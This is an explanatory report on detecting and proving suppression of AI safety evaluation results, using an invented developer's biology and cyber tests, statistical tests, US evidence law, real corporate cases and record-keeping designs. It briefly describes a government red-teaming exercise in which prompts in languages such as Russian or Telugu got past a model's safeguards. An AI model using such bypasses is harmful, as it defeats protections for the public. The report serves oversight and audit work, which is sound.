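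The analyst was careless to call the eight tasks "broken" in the note, because the questions themselves were fine. That would explain why the memo's count for the third run included all 100 tasks.

The auditor can test this story with the scores. If the leak caused the difference, it should appear only in the 30 tasks whose answers were in the file:

| Run | Solved, of the 30 leaked tasks | Solved, of the other 70 | Total |
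|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 34 | 58 |
| Second | 26 | 35 | 61 |
| Third, without the file | 15 | 34 | 49 |

With these figures, she would believe the engineer. She would also have to withdraw her pooled score of 56%, because it combines two invalid runs with a valid one.

In the version of the case that involved suppression, there was no file. The team leader heard about the 61% result at the Thursday meeting and asked for an identical run that evening. On Monday he added a rule about "unreliable runs" to the testing guide. He then moved both logs to a folder that only he could open, where a program erased files after 14 days. The auditor found the logs in a backup.

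| Question | Innocent version | Guilty version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rule predate the result? | Yes, by eight months | No, it came four days after the meeting |
| Did anyone write down the reason? | The engineer filed a report the same day | Nobody did |
| Who decided? | The engineer, with approval from a manager outside the team | The team leader alone |
| Did a better test replace it? | Yes, the same test without the leaked answers | No, only another run under the same conditions |
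| Can anyone retrieve the record? | Yes, from the usual archive | Only from a backup he didn't know about |
| Did staff treat welcome results alike? | They had voided a reassuring run of another model over a similar leak | They kept three reassuring runs that broke the new rule |

Even in the innocent version, staff should have entered the voided runs in the register and told the decision-makers about them. Failing to do so was poor record-keeping, but nobody knowingly hid a material result.

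Real cases will often be less clear. Suppose the file existed, but staff searched for leaks only because the score was alarming. They were right to void the runs, but a reviewer can't tell from one release whether they ever search as hard after a reassuring score.

### Comparing good and bad results over several releases

Suppose the auditor examines Northmoor's last several releases and finds 60 finished evaluations. A result counts as worrying if it reached the danger score staff had set beforehand, and as reassuring if it didn't. Someone who doesn't know which evaluations staff shelved should do this sorting.

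| Result | Shelved | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Worrying | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Staff shelved 10% of the reassuring evaluations and 45% of the worrying ones. Fisher's exact test shows how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. It takes the totals as given and imagines drawing the 13 shelved evaluations at random from the 60. Since a third of all the evaluations are worrying, such a draw would include four or five worrying ones on average. The probability of drawing nine or more is:

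$$p = \sum_{k=9}^{13} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{40}{13-k}}{\binom{60}{13}} \approx 0.003$$

In each term, the numerator counts the ways to choose *k* worrying evaluations and 13 − *k* reassuring ones, and the denominator counts all the ways to choose 13 from 60. The test is one-sided because the auditor asks only whether staff shelved worrying results more often than reassuring ones.

If shelving had nothing to do with the results, a gap this large would occur about three times in 1,000. That isn't the probability that Northmoor's staff are innocent. The calculation assumes that staff made 13 separate decisions to shelve evaluations. If five of the nine shelved evaluations with worrying results used the same faulty grading program and staff shelved them together, it would be fairer to count them as one. The comparison would then be 5 of 16 against 4 of 40, and *p* would rise to about 0.06.

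A small *p* can also have an innocent cause that isn't chance. Some faults make a model look more dangerous than it is. A grader may accept wrong answers, or the model may have seen the questions in training. Faulty tests will then be more common among the worrying results, and staff who retire every faulty test, whatever its score, will retire more worrying ones. (Other faults, such as a search tool that doesn't work, make a model look safer, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the faults all point one way.)

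She can investigate this by having reviewers judge all 60 evaluations without seeing the scores, much as they judged the biology tasks. She gives them the questions, the software and its bug history, and a timeline of checkpoints. She hides which evaluations staff shelved and removes remarks that would reveal the score, such as "result too high to be believable".

Suppose the reviewers find faults in 13 evaluations, and these are the same 13 that staff shelved. The faults then explain the whole gap. But suppose they find faults in only 12, of which eight were reassuring and four worrying:

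| What the reviewers found | Reassuring: shelved by staff | Worrying: shelved by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Sound | 0 of 32 | 5 of 16 |

Staff kept half of the faulty tests that made their models look safe. They also shelved five sound tests with worrying results and no sound test with a reassuring one. Among the 48 sound tests alone, the link between worrying results and shelving again has a *p* of about 0.003 by Fisher's exact test, and faults can't explain it.

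This still doesn't prove motive. Staff may have honestly believed those five tests were faulty. The table also combines decisions by different people over several years, and perhaps only one of them was hiding anything. The auditor can use the table mainly to identify the five decisions, then examine their records and question the people who made them.

A single release usually has too few evaluations to distinguish suppression from ordinary archiving statistically. If only one of 12 evaluations is worrying and staff shelve only that one, they would have had a 1 in 12 chance of shelving it even if they had picked at random.

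### US law on lost records

If a shelved record no longer exists, the legal consequences depend on when and why it disappeared. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party anticipates a lawsuit or reasonably should. A bad test score probably doesn't trigger the duty by itself. An engineer's written warning that a system card misleads the public might trigger it, and a letter like the one that 15 state attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August 2026 almost certainly would. Statutory retention periods apply whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit.

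Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a court can do about lost electronic records. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the duty to preserve those records comes from earlier court decisions, not from the rule. Before imposing sanctions, a court must find that the party should have kept the information because it anticipated litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and that nobody can restore or replace what it lost.

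The available remedies then depend on harm and intent. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court may order only what is necessary to cure that harm. It may impose harsher penalties only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, not if it was merely careless. In that case, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct a jury accordingly, or decide the whole case against that party.

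The 2006 version of the rule generally protected a party that lost information through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. In commentary reproduced by e-Discovery Team, the drafting committee said that this version hadn't dealt adequately with the growing volume of electronic records and that federal courts had developed very different standards. Since 2015, a developer that expects a lawsuit and leaves its 90-day deletion program running has had to show that it took reasonable steps to save the relevant logs.

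In the guilty version of the Northmoor case, the auditor recovered both logs from a backup, so a court couldn't impose sanctions under Rule 37(e) for losing them. The team leader's attempt to get rid of them would still be evidence of his intentions.

Criminal law may also apply. The main provision is 18 U.S.C. 1519, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*. It punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

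Section 1519 can apply before a federal investigation starts, because it also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. Biros (2011), discussing an appeals court's decision to uphold Geffrey Yielding's conviction, warns that impeding an organisation's own internal investigation can therefore be a federal crime. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent and a connection to a federal matter, so section 1519 might not apply if someone at Northmoor deleted a log only to frustrate California's enforcement of SB 53.

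### The Arthur Andersen ruling

Companies that delete records under a retention policy often cite *Arthur Andersen v. United States*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose finances were collapsing in 2001. Andersen's managers repeatedly told employees to follow the firm's retention policy, which required them to destroy documents. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the firm knew at the time that a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation was imminent and that the Commission would want those documents.

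A jury convicted Arthur Andersen under a witness-tampering law, 18 U.S.C. 1512(b), but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, the law required a defendant to be conscious of doing wrong and to have a particular official proceeding in mind. The judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding either. The Washington Legal Foundation (2005) also quotes the Court's remark that managers do nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid retention policy "under ordinary circumstances".

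The Court didn't decide that Andersen's shredding was innocent, and a firm that knows investigators are about to ask for its files is hardly in ordinary circumstances. Congress also added section 1519 in July 2002, too late to use against Andersen. A developer can rely on the ruling to defend a routine retention schedule, but it would need a much better explanation for suddenly reminding staff to follow that schedule days before a subpoena.

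### Volkswagen's deletions before a legal hold

A routine schedule has a recognisable pattern. It removes files of a certain age on every subject, at about the same rate each month, and nobody has to ask for it. Volkswagen's deletions in 2015 looked very different. The company had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The statement of facts in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice describes what happened as Volkswagen prepared to admit this to American regulators:

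- On 26 August, lawyers at its American subsidiary sent the text of a legal hold to a lawyer at the German headquarters, whom the agreement calls Attorney A.
- On 27 August, Attorney A told several engineers that a hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. Several of them understood this as advice to delete.
- On 31 August he repeated the advice at another meeting, and more people deleted files, including supervisors.
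- On 1 September the hold took effect at headquarters. Around the same day, at least two employees asked people at another company to delete its copies.
- On 3 September a supervisor obtained a hard drive containing managers' emails. He later asked his assistant to throw it away.

About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents. Volkswagen later recovered many of them and reported the deletions to prosecutors. It pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and two other crimes, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine for all three.

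Attorney A's words were ambiguous, because a lawyer might properly tell people to check their documents before a hold so that they know what to keep. But the timing and the choice of files make it hard to believe that the people who deleted them did so innocently. They deleted files on a single subject in the few days before a hold they had just heard about, and some tried to remove copies outside the company. The agreement also states that they acted to protect Volkswagen and themselves from legal consequences.

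An auditor can look for the same pattern in a developer's deletion records. If logs are normally deleted after 90 days, she should ask why one was deleted after 20. If staff normally delete a few files a week by hand and then delete hundreds in two days, she should find out what they had just learned. She should also check earlier years, since Volkswagen supervisors told engineers in July 2012, three years before the hold, to destroy a document explaining the software.

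### OpenAI withdraws its support for two coding tests

OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 is closer to ordinary archiving. The test, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete such tasks was then part of the medium risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework, so the test measured more than commercial usefulness.

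OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that the graders for many problems rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that the question never mentioned. The second is that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, evidently because they had seen them in training. The first fault lowers models' scores and the second raises them, so the reasons don't obviously favour the company.

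To measure the first fault, OpenAI inspected 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems in the same way, so the 82 faulty problems are a minimum, equal to about 16% of the whole test. The audit would also have missed most problems that accept wrong solutions, since models tend to pass those.

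OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, which turned out to have similar faults. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation.

That second audit was partly blind. Five engineers judged each task from the question, the grading code and the reference solution before they saw any model's attempt. But they reviewed only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they may have expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

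OpenAI does well on most of the questions that separate ordinary archiving from suppression. It published its reasons and evidence when it made each decision, named a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and left the old scores and problems public. Outsiders could check the reasons, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, labels the test "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

The weakest part of the case for ordinary archiving is that OpenAI doesn't cite an earlier rule on when to retire a test. It began to question this one after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so a sceptic could suspect the company of dropping a test that made progress look slow. But OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

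### An unpublished government study

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran the exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For instance, by asking in languages such as Russian or Telugu, they could get Meta's Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups. NIST never published the report on the exercise, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which is based on reporting by WIRED.

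People disagree about why NIST held the report back. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that it wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, which suggests that the reluctance to publish began before the change of government. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

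One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out. The participant notes that it was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. They know first-hand that the report existed, but don't claim to know who stopped it. Some information about the exercise has since emerged in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which discusses it as a case study but calls the agency only an "undisclosed" government partner.

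OpenAI's decision can be checked against its published reasons, but nobody has publicly identified who made the decision on the NIST report or produced a reason from the time. The timing fits a political motive, but a change of government also delays a lot of routine work. An investigator would want the emails about publication and a list of other NIST reports that were ready that winter. If NIST published harmless reports on schedule and held back only this one, the political explanation would be much stronger.

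In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports. In November the centre still wasn't publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Because the halt covers good and bad results alike, comparing how the two were treated can't show whether officials wanted to hide a particular result. An investigator would have to find out which assessments the centre was about to publish when officials told it to stop, and whether those officials had read them.

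## Reaching a finding

The auditor of Northmoor, the invented developer, now has to turn her evidence into a conclusion that the board can act on and the people blamed can answer. A finding of suppression has five parts: the evaluation existed, its result was material, someone was entitled to the result, somebody withheld it from them, and whoever withheld it did so knowingly. She needs evidence for each part, and strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another.

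### The five parts

The table applies them to the two biology runs missing from Northmoor's register.

| Part | What usually settles it | The two biology runs |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation existed | Job records and raw logs | The auditor has both raw logs, and they match two jobs on checkpoint 7 |
| The result was material | The developer's own thresholds, then judgement | Larch scored 58% and 61%; Northmoor orders deeper tests at 55% |
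| Someone was entitled to it | Laws, contracts, the safety framework, job descriptions | The chief executive decides on the release |
| Somebody withheld it | The decision memo, its drafts, and interviews with the people who received it | The memo gives only the 49% run; the chief executive says nobody told him about the others |
| They did so knowingly | Usually inference from timing, messages and witnesses | The team leader denies it |

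An auditor can normally prove from records that a test existed and who was entitled to the result. If a threshold was written down, the auditor can use it to decide whether the result was material, but a worrying result with no threshold calls for judgement. Withholding is harder to prove, because a result missing from the memo may still have reached the chief executive in conversation. The auditor therefore has to ask the chief executive.

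Auditors usually have to infer intent, since few people write down that they are hiding something. A second person who attended the Thursday meeting confirms that the engineer reported the 61% score there, so the team leader knew about it, but that doesn't prove he chose to withhold it. The team leader says he assumed the engineer would register the run, and the auditor still has to decide whether to believe him.

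Small doubts about several parts add up. If she were 90% sure of each of the five parts, and the doubts were unrelated, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the biology runs, the first four parts are close to certain, so nearly all the doubt is about intent.

The cyber test, which the memo and the system card both leave out, needs its own finding. Every draft of the memo lists the same 11 evaluations, and the writer says he copied the list from the memo for Northmoor's previous model. The engineer who ran the test entered the score in the register and assumed the writer would see it. Nobody contradicts either of them. The auditor can prove the omission, but she has no evidence that anyone intended it.

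### Materiality and effect

A result can be material even if it would not have changed the decision. Northmoor's chief executive may say that he would have released Larch anyway, and he may be right, since the deeper tests might have cleared the model. That would bear on the effect of the missing scores but would not settle whether they were material.

American securities law draws the same distinction. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The test does not require proof that the shareholder would have voted differently. The biology scores easily meet a test like this, because Northmoor's own rule required staff to act on them.

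The chief executive's statement is also weak evidence about the effect, because he is defending a decision he has already made. The auditor would learn more from earlier releases. If Northmoor delayed each previous model that crossed a threshold, it would probably have delayed Larch too.

An auditor can find that someone suppressed a result without establishing what effect this had. Fraud claims, by contrast, normally require proof that someone relied on a false statement and was harmed as a result. The effect of the suppression matters most when people decide what to do next, such as whether to withdraw the model or how much compensation to pay.

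### Standards of proof

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | High, but not absolute, confidence that a statement has no material error | Financial audits, and other audits that adopt the standard |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | Most civil lawsuits; many workplace investigations |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability | Some civil questions, such as whether to award punitive damages in Florida or California |
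| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt about guilt | Criminal trials, including those for destroying evidence |

Reasonable assurance is a level of confidence in something the company has stated, such as "this register is complete", while the other three standards apply to an accusation. An auditor who can't reach that level can't endorse the statement, so a company can fail an audit without any finding that someone hid a test.

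Courts don't attach official percentages to the two highest standards of proof, but commentators often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt above 90%. Evidence that satisfies one court can fail in another, so a company might have to pay a civil penalty over conduct for which no jury would convict its managers.

An auditor hired by a board isn't bound by any of these standards unless her contract or a professional rule specifies one, so the contract should specify one. "More likely than not" is a sensible standard for deciding whether to test Larch again, since a needless test does little harm. The board should want stronger evidence before it dismisses someone for dishonesty.

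### Combining the evidence of intent

Suppose the biology case is less clear than either version told earlier. Nobody can establish whether a file of answers was on the test machine, and the testing guide has no editing history. Two pieces of evidence about the team leader's intentions remain:

- The engineer who ran the test says that the team leader told him not to register the two runs. The engineer may be covering up his own mistake. The auditor judges that he would be four times as likely to give this account if the team leader had hidden the scores as if he hadn't.
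- An anonymous complaint reached Northmoor's internal channel before the release. Its author describes the team leader asking for a draft memo without the high biology scores. The auditor judges this three times as likely if he hid them.

She also needs a starting point. She assumes that when a bad result is missing from a memo, the manager responsible hid it on purpose in one case out of ten. That makes the prior odds of suppression 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds:

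$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 3 = \frac{12}{9} \qquad P(\text{suppression}) = \frac{12}{12+9} \approx 57\%$$

This is enough for "more likely than not" but not for clear and convincing evidence. The two factors multiply to 12, and their product would have to be 27 to reach 75% or 171 to reach 95%.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the engineer also wrote the anonymous complaint, the auditor has heard from one person twice and should count his account once, which gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. The complaint would still have some value, because it would show that he told a similar story before an inquiry gave him a reason to blame someone else. If that raised the factor for his account from 4 to 5, the probability would be 36%, well below the lowest standard.

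She shouldn't try to identify the author, who was promised anonymity, but she can check whether the complaint includes anything the engineer was unlikely to know. If it accurately describes a meeting he didn't attend, she has some reason to treat the complaint as a separate source and keep the 57%, though he could have heard about the meeting from a colleague.

The other assumptions matter about as much:

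| Assumption | Odds | Probability of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| The engineer's account multiplies the odds by 3, not 4 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| One such omission in 20 is deliberate, not one in ten | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| One such omission in five is deliberate | 12 to 4 | 75% |
| The engineer wrote the complaint | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Nobody has measured how often AI developers' omissions are deliberate, and the factors of 3 and 4 are her own estimates. The calculation is useful mainly as a check on her reasoning. If she includes the "57%" in her report, she should state the assumptions beside it, or readers will mistake it for a measurement.

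### When the developer refuses access

Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence either qualify their opinion, by naming the part they couldn't check, or decline to give one. An AI auditor can do the same. If a company refuses to provide evidence and gives no adequate reason, she can also draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The strength of that inference depends on how often honest developers refuse similar requests. Suppose that 60% of developers with a bad result to hide would withhold a particular log, and that 30% of honest developers would too, because they worry about security. A refusal then doubles the odds that the developer is hiding a bad result. If those odds were 1 to 9 before the refusal, they become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, so the refusal alone is a poor basis for a finding of suppression. It would be stronger evidence if the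 developer had readily handed over similar logs with reassuring results.

A refusal also doesn't identify who hid the result, if anyone did. The lawyer who turned down the request may never have seen the log. (A court has stronger powers when someone has deliberately destroyed evidence.)

### The right of reply

Before the auditor finishes her report, she sends Northmoor the draft findings and the evidence for each one. She sends the team leader the parts about him separately, because the company might prefer to blame one employee. She removes anything that could identify the anonymous complainant. Two weeks is probably long enough to reply to a report on a single release.

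Those under investigation can correct errors, explain what happened and supply more records, but they can't veto a finding. The investigator keeps a list of the changes she makes in response and publishes their replies with the report.

The team leader's reply can overturn the case against him. If he produces a message telling the chief executive about the 61% score, he didn't withhold it, and the auditor has to ask the chief executive why he denied knowing. A bare denial changes much less, because the team leader would probably deny the accusation whether or not it was true, but the auditor should still report the denial.

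### Wording the conclusion

Northmoor's report needs all four of the usual outcomes. Ten of the 12 evaluations showed no discrepancies, so for those the auditor can write that she found no sign of suppression:

> We compared every recorded run of these ten evaluations with the decision memo and the system card. We found no sign that anyone withheld or altered a material result. We could not check tests that left no record.

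An auditor who reports "no sign" of suppression has to describe her search, because the finding is a claim about that search. If she took most of the company's documents on trust, as at the lowest AI Assurance Level, she would have to say so.

Two engineers also questioned Larch by hand from their laptops. For those sessions the records are insufficient:

> Northmoor has no record of these sessions. We cannot tell whether they produced a material result, or whether anyone withheld one.

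If Northmoor had refused to hand over records it had, she would add the date of the request and the reason it gave for refusing. She should avoid phrases such as "troubling questions remain", because she would be accusing people without stating what they did.

The cyber test is an omission without proof of intent:

> Larch solved 23 of 50 cyber tasks, above Northmoor's danger line of 20. Northmoor left this material result out of the decision memo and the system card. The evidence does not show that anyone did so knowingly.

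For the biology runs, she can report suppression if she states the standard:

> Larch scored 58% and 61% in two biology runs, above the 55% level at which Northmoor orders deeper tests. The decision memo reported only a third run, which scored 49%. We find it more likely than not that the team leader deliberately kept the two higher scores from the chief executive. The evidence does not meet a higher standard of proof. The team leader denies deliberately withholding the scores, and his reply follows.

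If she later learned that the engineer had written the complaint, she would have to withdraw this conclusion and use the wording for the cyber test instead.

### Has anyone made such a finding about a real developer?

As of December 2026, no court, regulator or outside auditor appears to have publicly found that a frontier developer suppressed an internal safety evaluation. A confidential audit or settlement could contain such a finding.

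Florida's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The factual allegations in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, are narrower. They don't identify any evaluation whose result OpenAI hid. The most relevant ones concern Altman:

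- In December 2022 he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel hadn't approved some of them. At the same meeting he didn't mention that a product had gone out without a required safety review.
- In 2023 he told OpenAI's president that, on legal advice, a new model didn't need a safety review. The company's general counsel was "confused" about where he had got that impression.
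- In 2024 he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more than a week to test GPT-4o.

If the allegation about the unreviewed product is true, Altman concealed the lack of a completed review, not a test result, from people who were entitled to know about it. The GPT-4o allegation is about rushed testing, and Florida leaves out the Preparedness team representative's view that the week was enough.

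Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The report is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but it is poor evidence of concealment because OpenAI published it.

Florida makes its allegations "upon information and belief", except those about the defendants' public statements, meaning it believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. Many come from press reports, especially a New Yorker article based on more than 100 interviews. The state also points to OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with the board. OpenAI reinstated him within days, and said in March 2024 that an outside law firm had found that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety. Florida alleges that the law firm never wrote a report, which would make its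 reasoning hard to check.

Even if Florida wins, the court may not have to decide whether OpenAI suppressed anything. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation of its consumer law. A company can violate the law willfully even if it only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, whereas suppression requires actual knowledge. The fraud claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, not its reporting of test results.

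The case has so far been mostly about procedure. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*). A federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked the state court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. In October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request but reported no ruling. Even if granted, the order would be a provisional judgement made before a trial.

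OpenAI's public answers don't directly address the suppression claim. In WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and would work with states on industry-wide rules. The lawsuit also blames ChatGPT for helping the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI had earlier denied that ChatGPT was responsible. Not answering an allegation in the press isn't an admission, since companies often save their detailed defence for court.

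Other states may bring claims later. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including its models, policies and treatment of minors (Lyn, 2026). OpenAI said it would engage constructively. A subpoena can uncover evidence of suppression, but sending one doesn't mean investigators have found any.

| Matter | Most relevant claim | Position in late 2026 |
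|---|---|---|
| Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings | Back in state court; no finding on the facts reported |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tests models | Filed on 16 November; no ruling reported |
| The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI | OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week | Allegation not yet proved |
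| Subpoena from 42 attorneys general | None; the states are gathering documents | Investigation |

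## Record-keeping that makes suppression visible

The auditor of Northmoor, the invented developer, had to search job logs, read raw logs and interview staff to learn about two biology runs, and she still couldn't prove beyond doubt that anyone had hidden them on purpose. She had to reconstruct so much because Northmoor let staff run tests without registering them and write decision memos without listing every run. If Northmoor had required both, the chief executive would have seen all three biology scores before he approved Larch.

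### Registering the test before the run

Suppose an engineer has to register the biology test, as evaluation 9, before running it. The entry lists the checkpoint, safeguards, tools, 100 tasks and number of tries at each task. It also includes the 55% threshold, the faults that would void a run, and how staff will combine the scores if they repeat the test. Scientists call this pre-registration, and several fields adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate.

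Pre-registration makes it harder to move a threshold or invent an exclusion rule after seeing a score. To get full credit on one STREAM criterion from McCaslin and colleagues, a report must state whether the developer pre-registered its interpretation of possible results, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, would also have testers record the score they expect and the deviations they will allow. The expected score is useful later because people tend to look for faults in a test when its result surprises them.

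*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an unusually strict preregistration. On 25 March 2026 the researchers committed to datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds. They then tested six models that hadn't existed on that date, so they couldn't have chosen the rules to suit the results. They treated the test of the first model, Grok 4.20, as confirmatory and the other five as exploratory.

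A developer can't promise as much, because its staff have usually tested earlier checkpoints and can guess roughly what the next one will score. Northmoor's register should therefore list the runs that staff had already seen when they set the threshold.

Plans also change for good reasons, so a long list of dated amendments is less worrying than a plan that supposedly never changed. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation choices affect model rankings, reports 147 logged amendments, each with a verification record. The researchers also kept every negative result.

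### A job that can't start without a number

The program that assigns work to Northmoor's shared computers should refuse any job that loads a version of Larch unless the job has a register number. The three biology runs would be numbered 9-1, 9-2 and 9-3, and nobody could later claim to have forgotten to register two of them. Crashed jobs would get numbers too, so all 200 evaluation jobs would be in the register.

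An engineer could still enter a false description, such as calling a biology run a software check. To prevent this, the program should automatically copy the checkpoint's checksum and the task file's name into the register. The rule also has to cover staff who question a model by hand from a laptop. Someone outside the evaluation team should control the program, because an administrator could bypass it. Staff also shouldn't be able to copy checkpoints to machines the program doesn't manage.

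### Saving the raw log

The evaluation software should save a raw log of every run automatically. Inspect, a program from Britain's AI Security Institute, already does this. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, the program writes a log for each evaluation task, even if the run fails or someone interrupts it. Retrying a failed run creates a new log and leaves the old one in place.

Each Inspect log contains a run number, the start time, the model, the settings and the software versions. It also shows the exact version of the evaluation code and whether anyone had changed that code without recording the change. Auditors need to distinguish runs that stopped because of an error from runs that a person cancelled, and Inspect marks them differently.

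By default, Inspect would have logged both of the missing biology runs, but in a folder beside the engineer's other work, where the engineer could edit or delete the logs. Northmoor should send the logs to storage where the software can add files but the evaluation team can't change or remove them. Inspect also lets a company run its own code when an evaluation starts, and that code could conveniently record the register number.

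### A reason for every stopped or excluded run

Anyone who stops a run, or excludes all or part of it, should have to choose a reason code from a short list. The list might include a crash, a broken tool, leaked answers, the wrong checkpoint and "the result looked wrong". The last belongs there because people do stop runs for that reason, and an honest engineer needs an accurate code. For runs used in the release decision, a second person who hasn't seen the score should approve each exclusion.

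Inspect has a command for excluding individual tasks. It records an author and a reason, keeps the earlier score in the task's history and recalculates the total. If Northmoor's analyst had used it to drop the eight "broken" tasks, the score would have fallen from 58% to 54%, but anyone who opened the log could have seen the original grades. But the command rewrites the log file in place, and the person running it can enter any author's name. The history is trustworthy only if Northmoor keeps the original file somewhere the analyst can't reach.

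### A memo that lists every run

Software should fill in the decision memo's list of runs from the register, so that the writer can comment on a row but can't remove it. For evaluation 9, the chief executive would have read something like this:

| Run | Result | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 9-1 | 58 of 100 | Analyst asks to exclude eight tasks, which would give 50 of 92, or 54%; not yet approved |
| 9-2 | 61 of 100 | None |
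| 9-3 | 49 of 100 | None |
| All runs | 168 of 300, or 56% | Above the 55% threshold; deeper tests required |

Generating the list from the register would also have prevented the cyber test's omission, because the list would have included the test's result of 23 out of 50 even if the memo's writer forgot it.

The memo should have space for anyone who worked on the tests to record dissent. The chief executive should sign the version he reads, because without a signed copy the auditor had to rely on his word that nobody had told him about the higher scores.

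Staff may write less candidly if they know that a court can order the company to hand over its records. A dissent such as "we are releasing this too early" would be damaging in a lawsuit. No record system removes this problem, but Northmoor can reduce it by making only factual fields compulsory, such as the score, the status and the reason code. Keeping dissent out of the records also protects the company less than it may seem to, because a subpoena can cover chat messages, where people often write more carelessly. A dated reason can also protect innocent staff. In the innocent version of the biology case, the engineer's same-day report about the leaked answers was some of the best evidence in his favour. Some people will still share their doubts only by phone, so an investigator shouldn't infer from a lack of written dissent that everyone agreed.

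### Logging deletions

Northmoor will eventually delete old logs, and California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it set no minimum period for keeping them. A deletion log should record each deleted file's register number, the date of deletion, the rule that allowed it and the name of the person who approved it. That person shouldn't belong to the evaluation team. For routine deletions, one person can approve the schedule in advance, and the program that erases the files can then list each one in the log.

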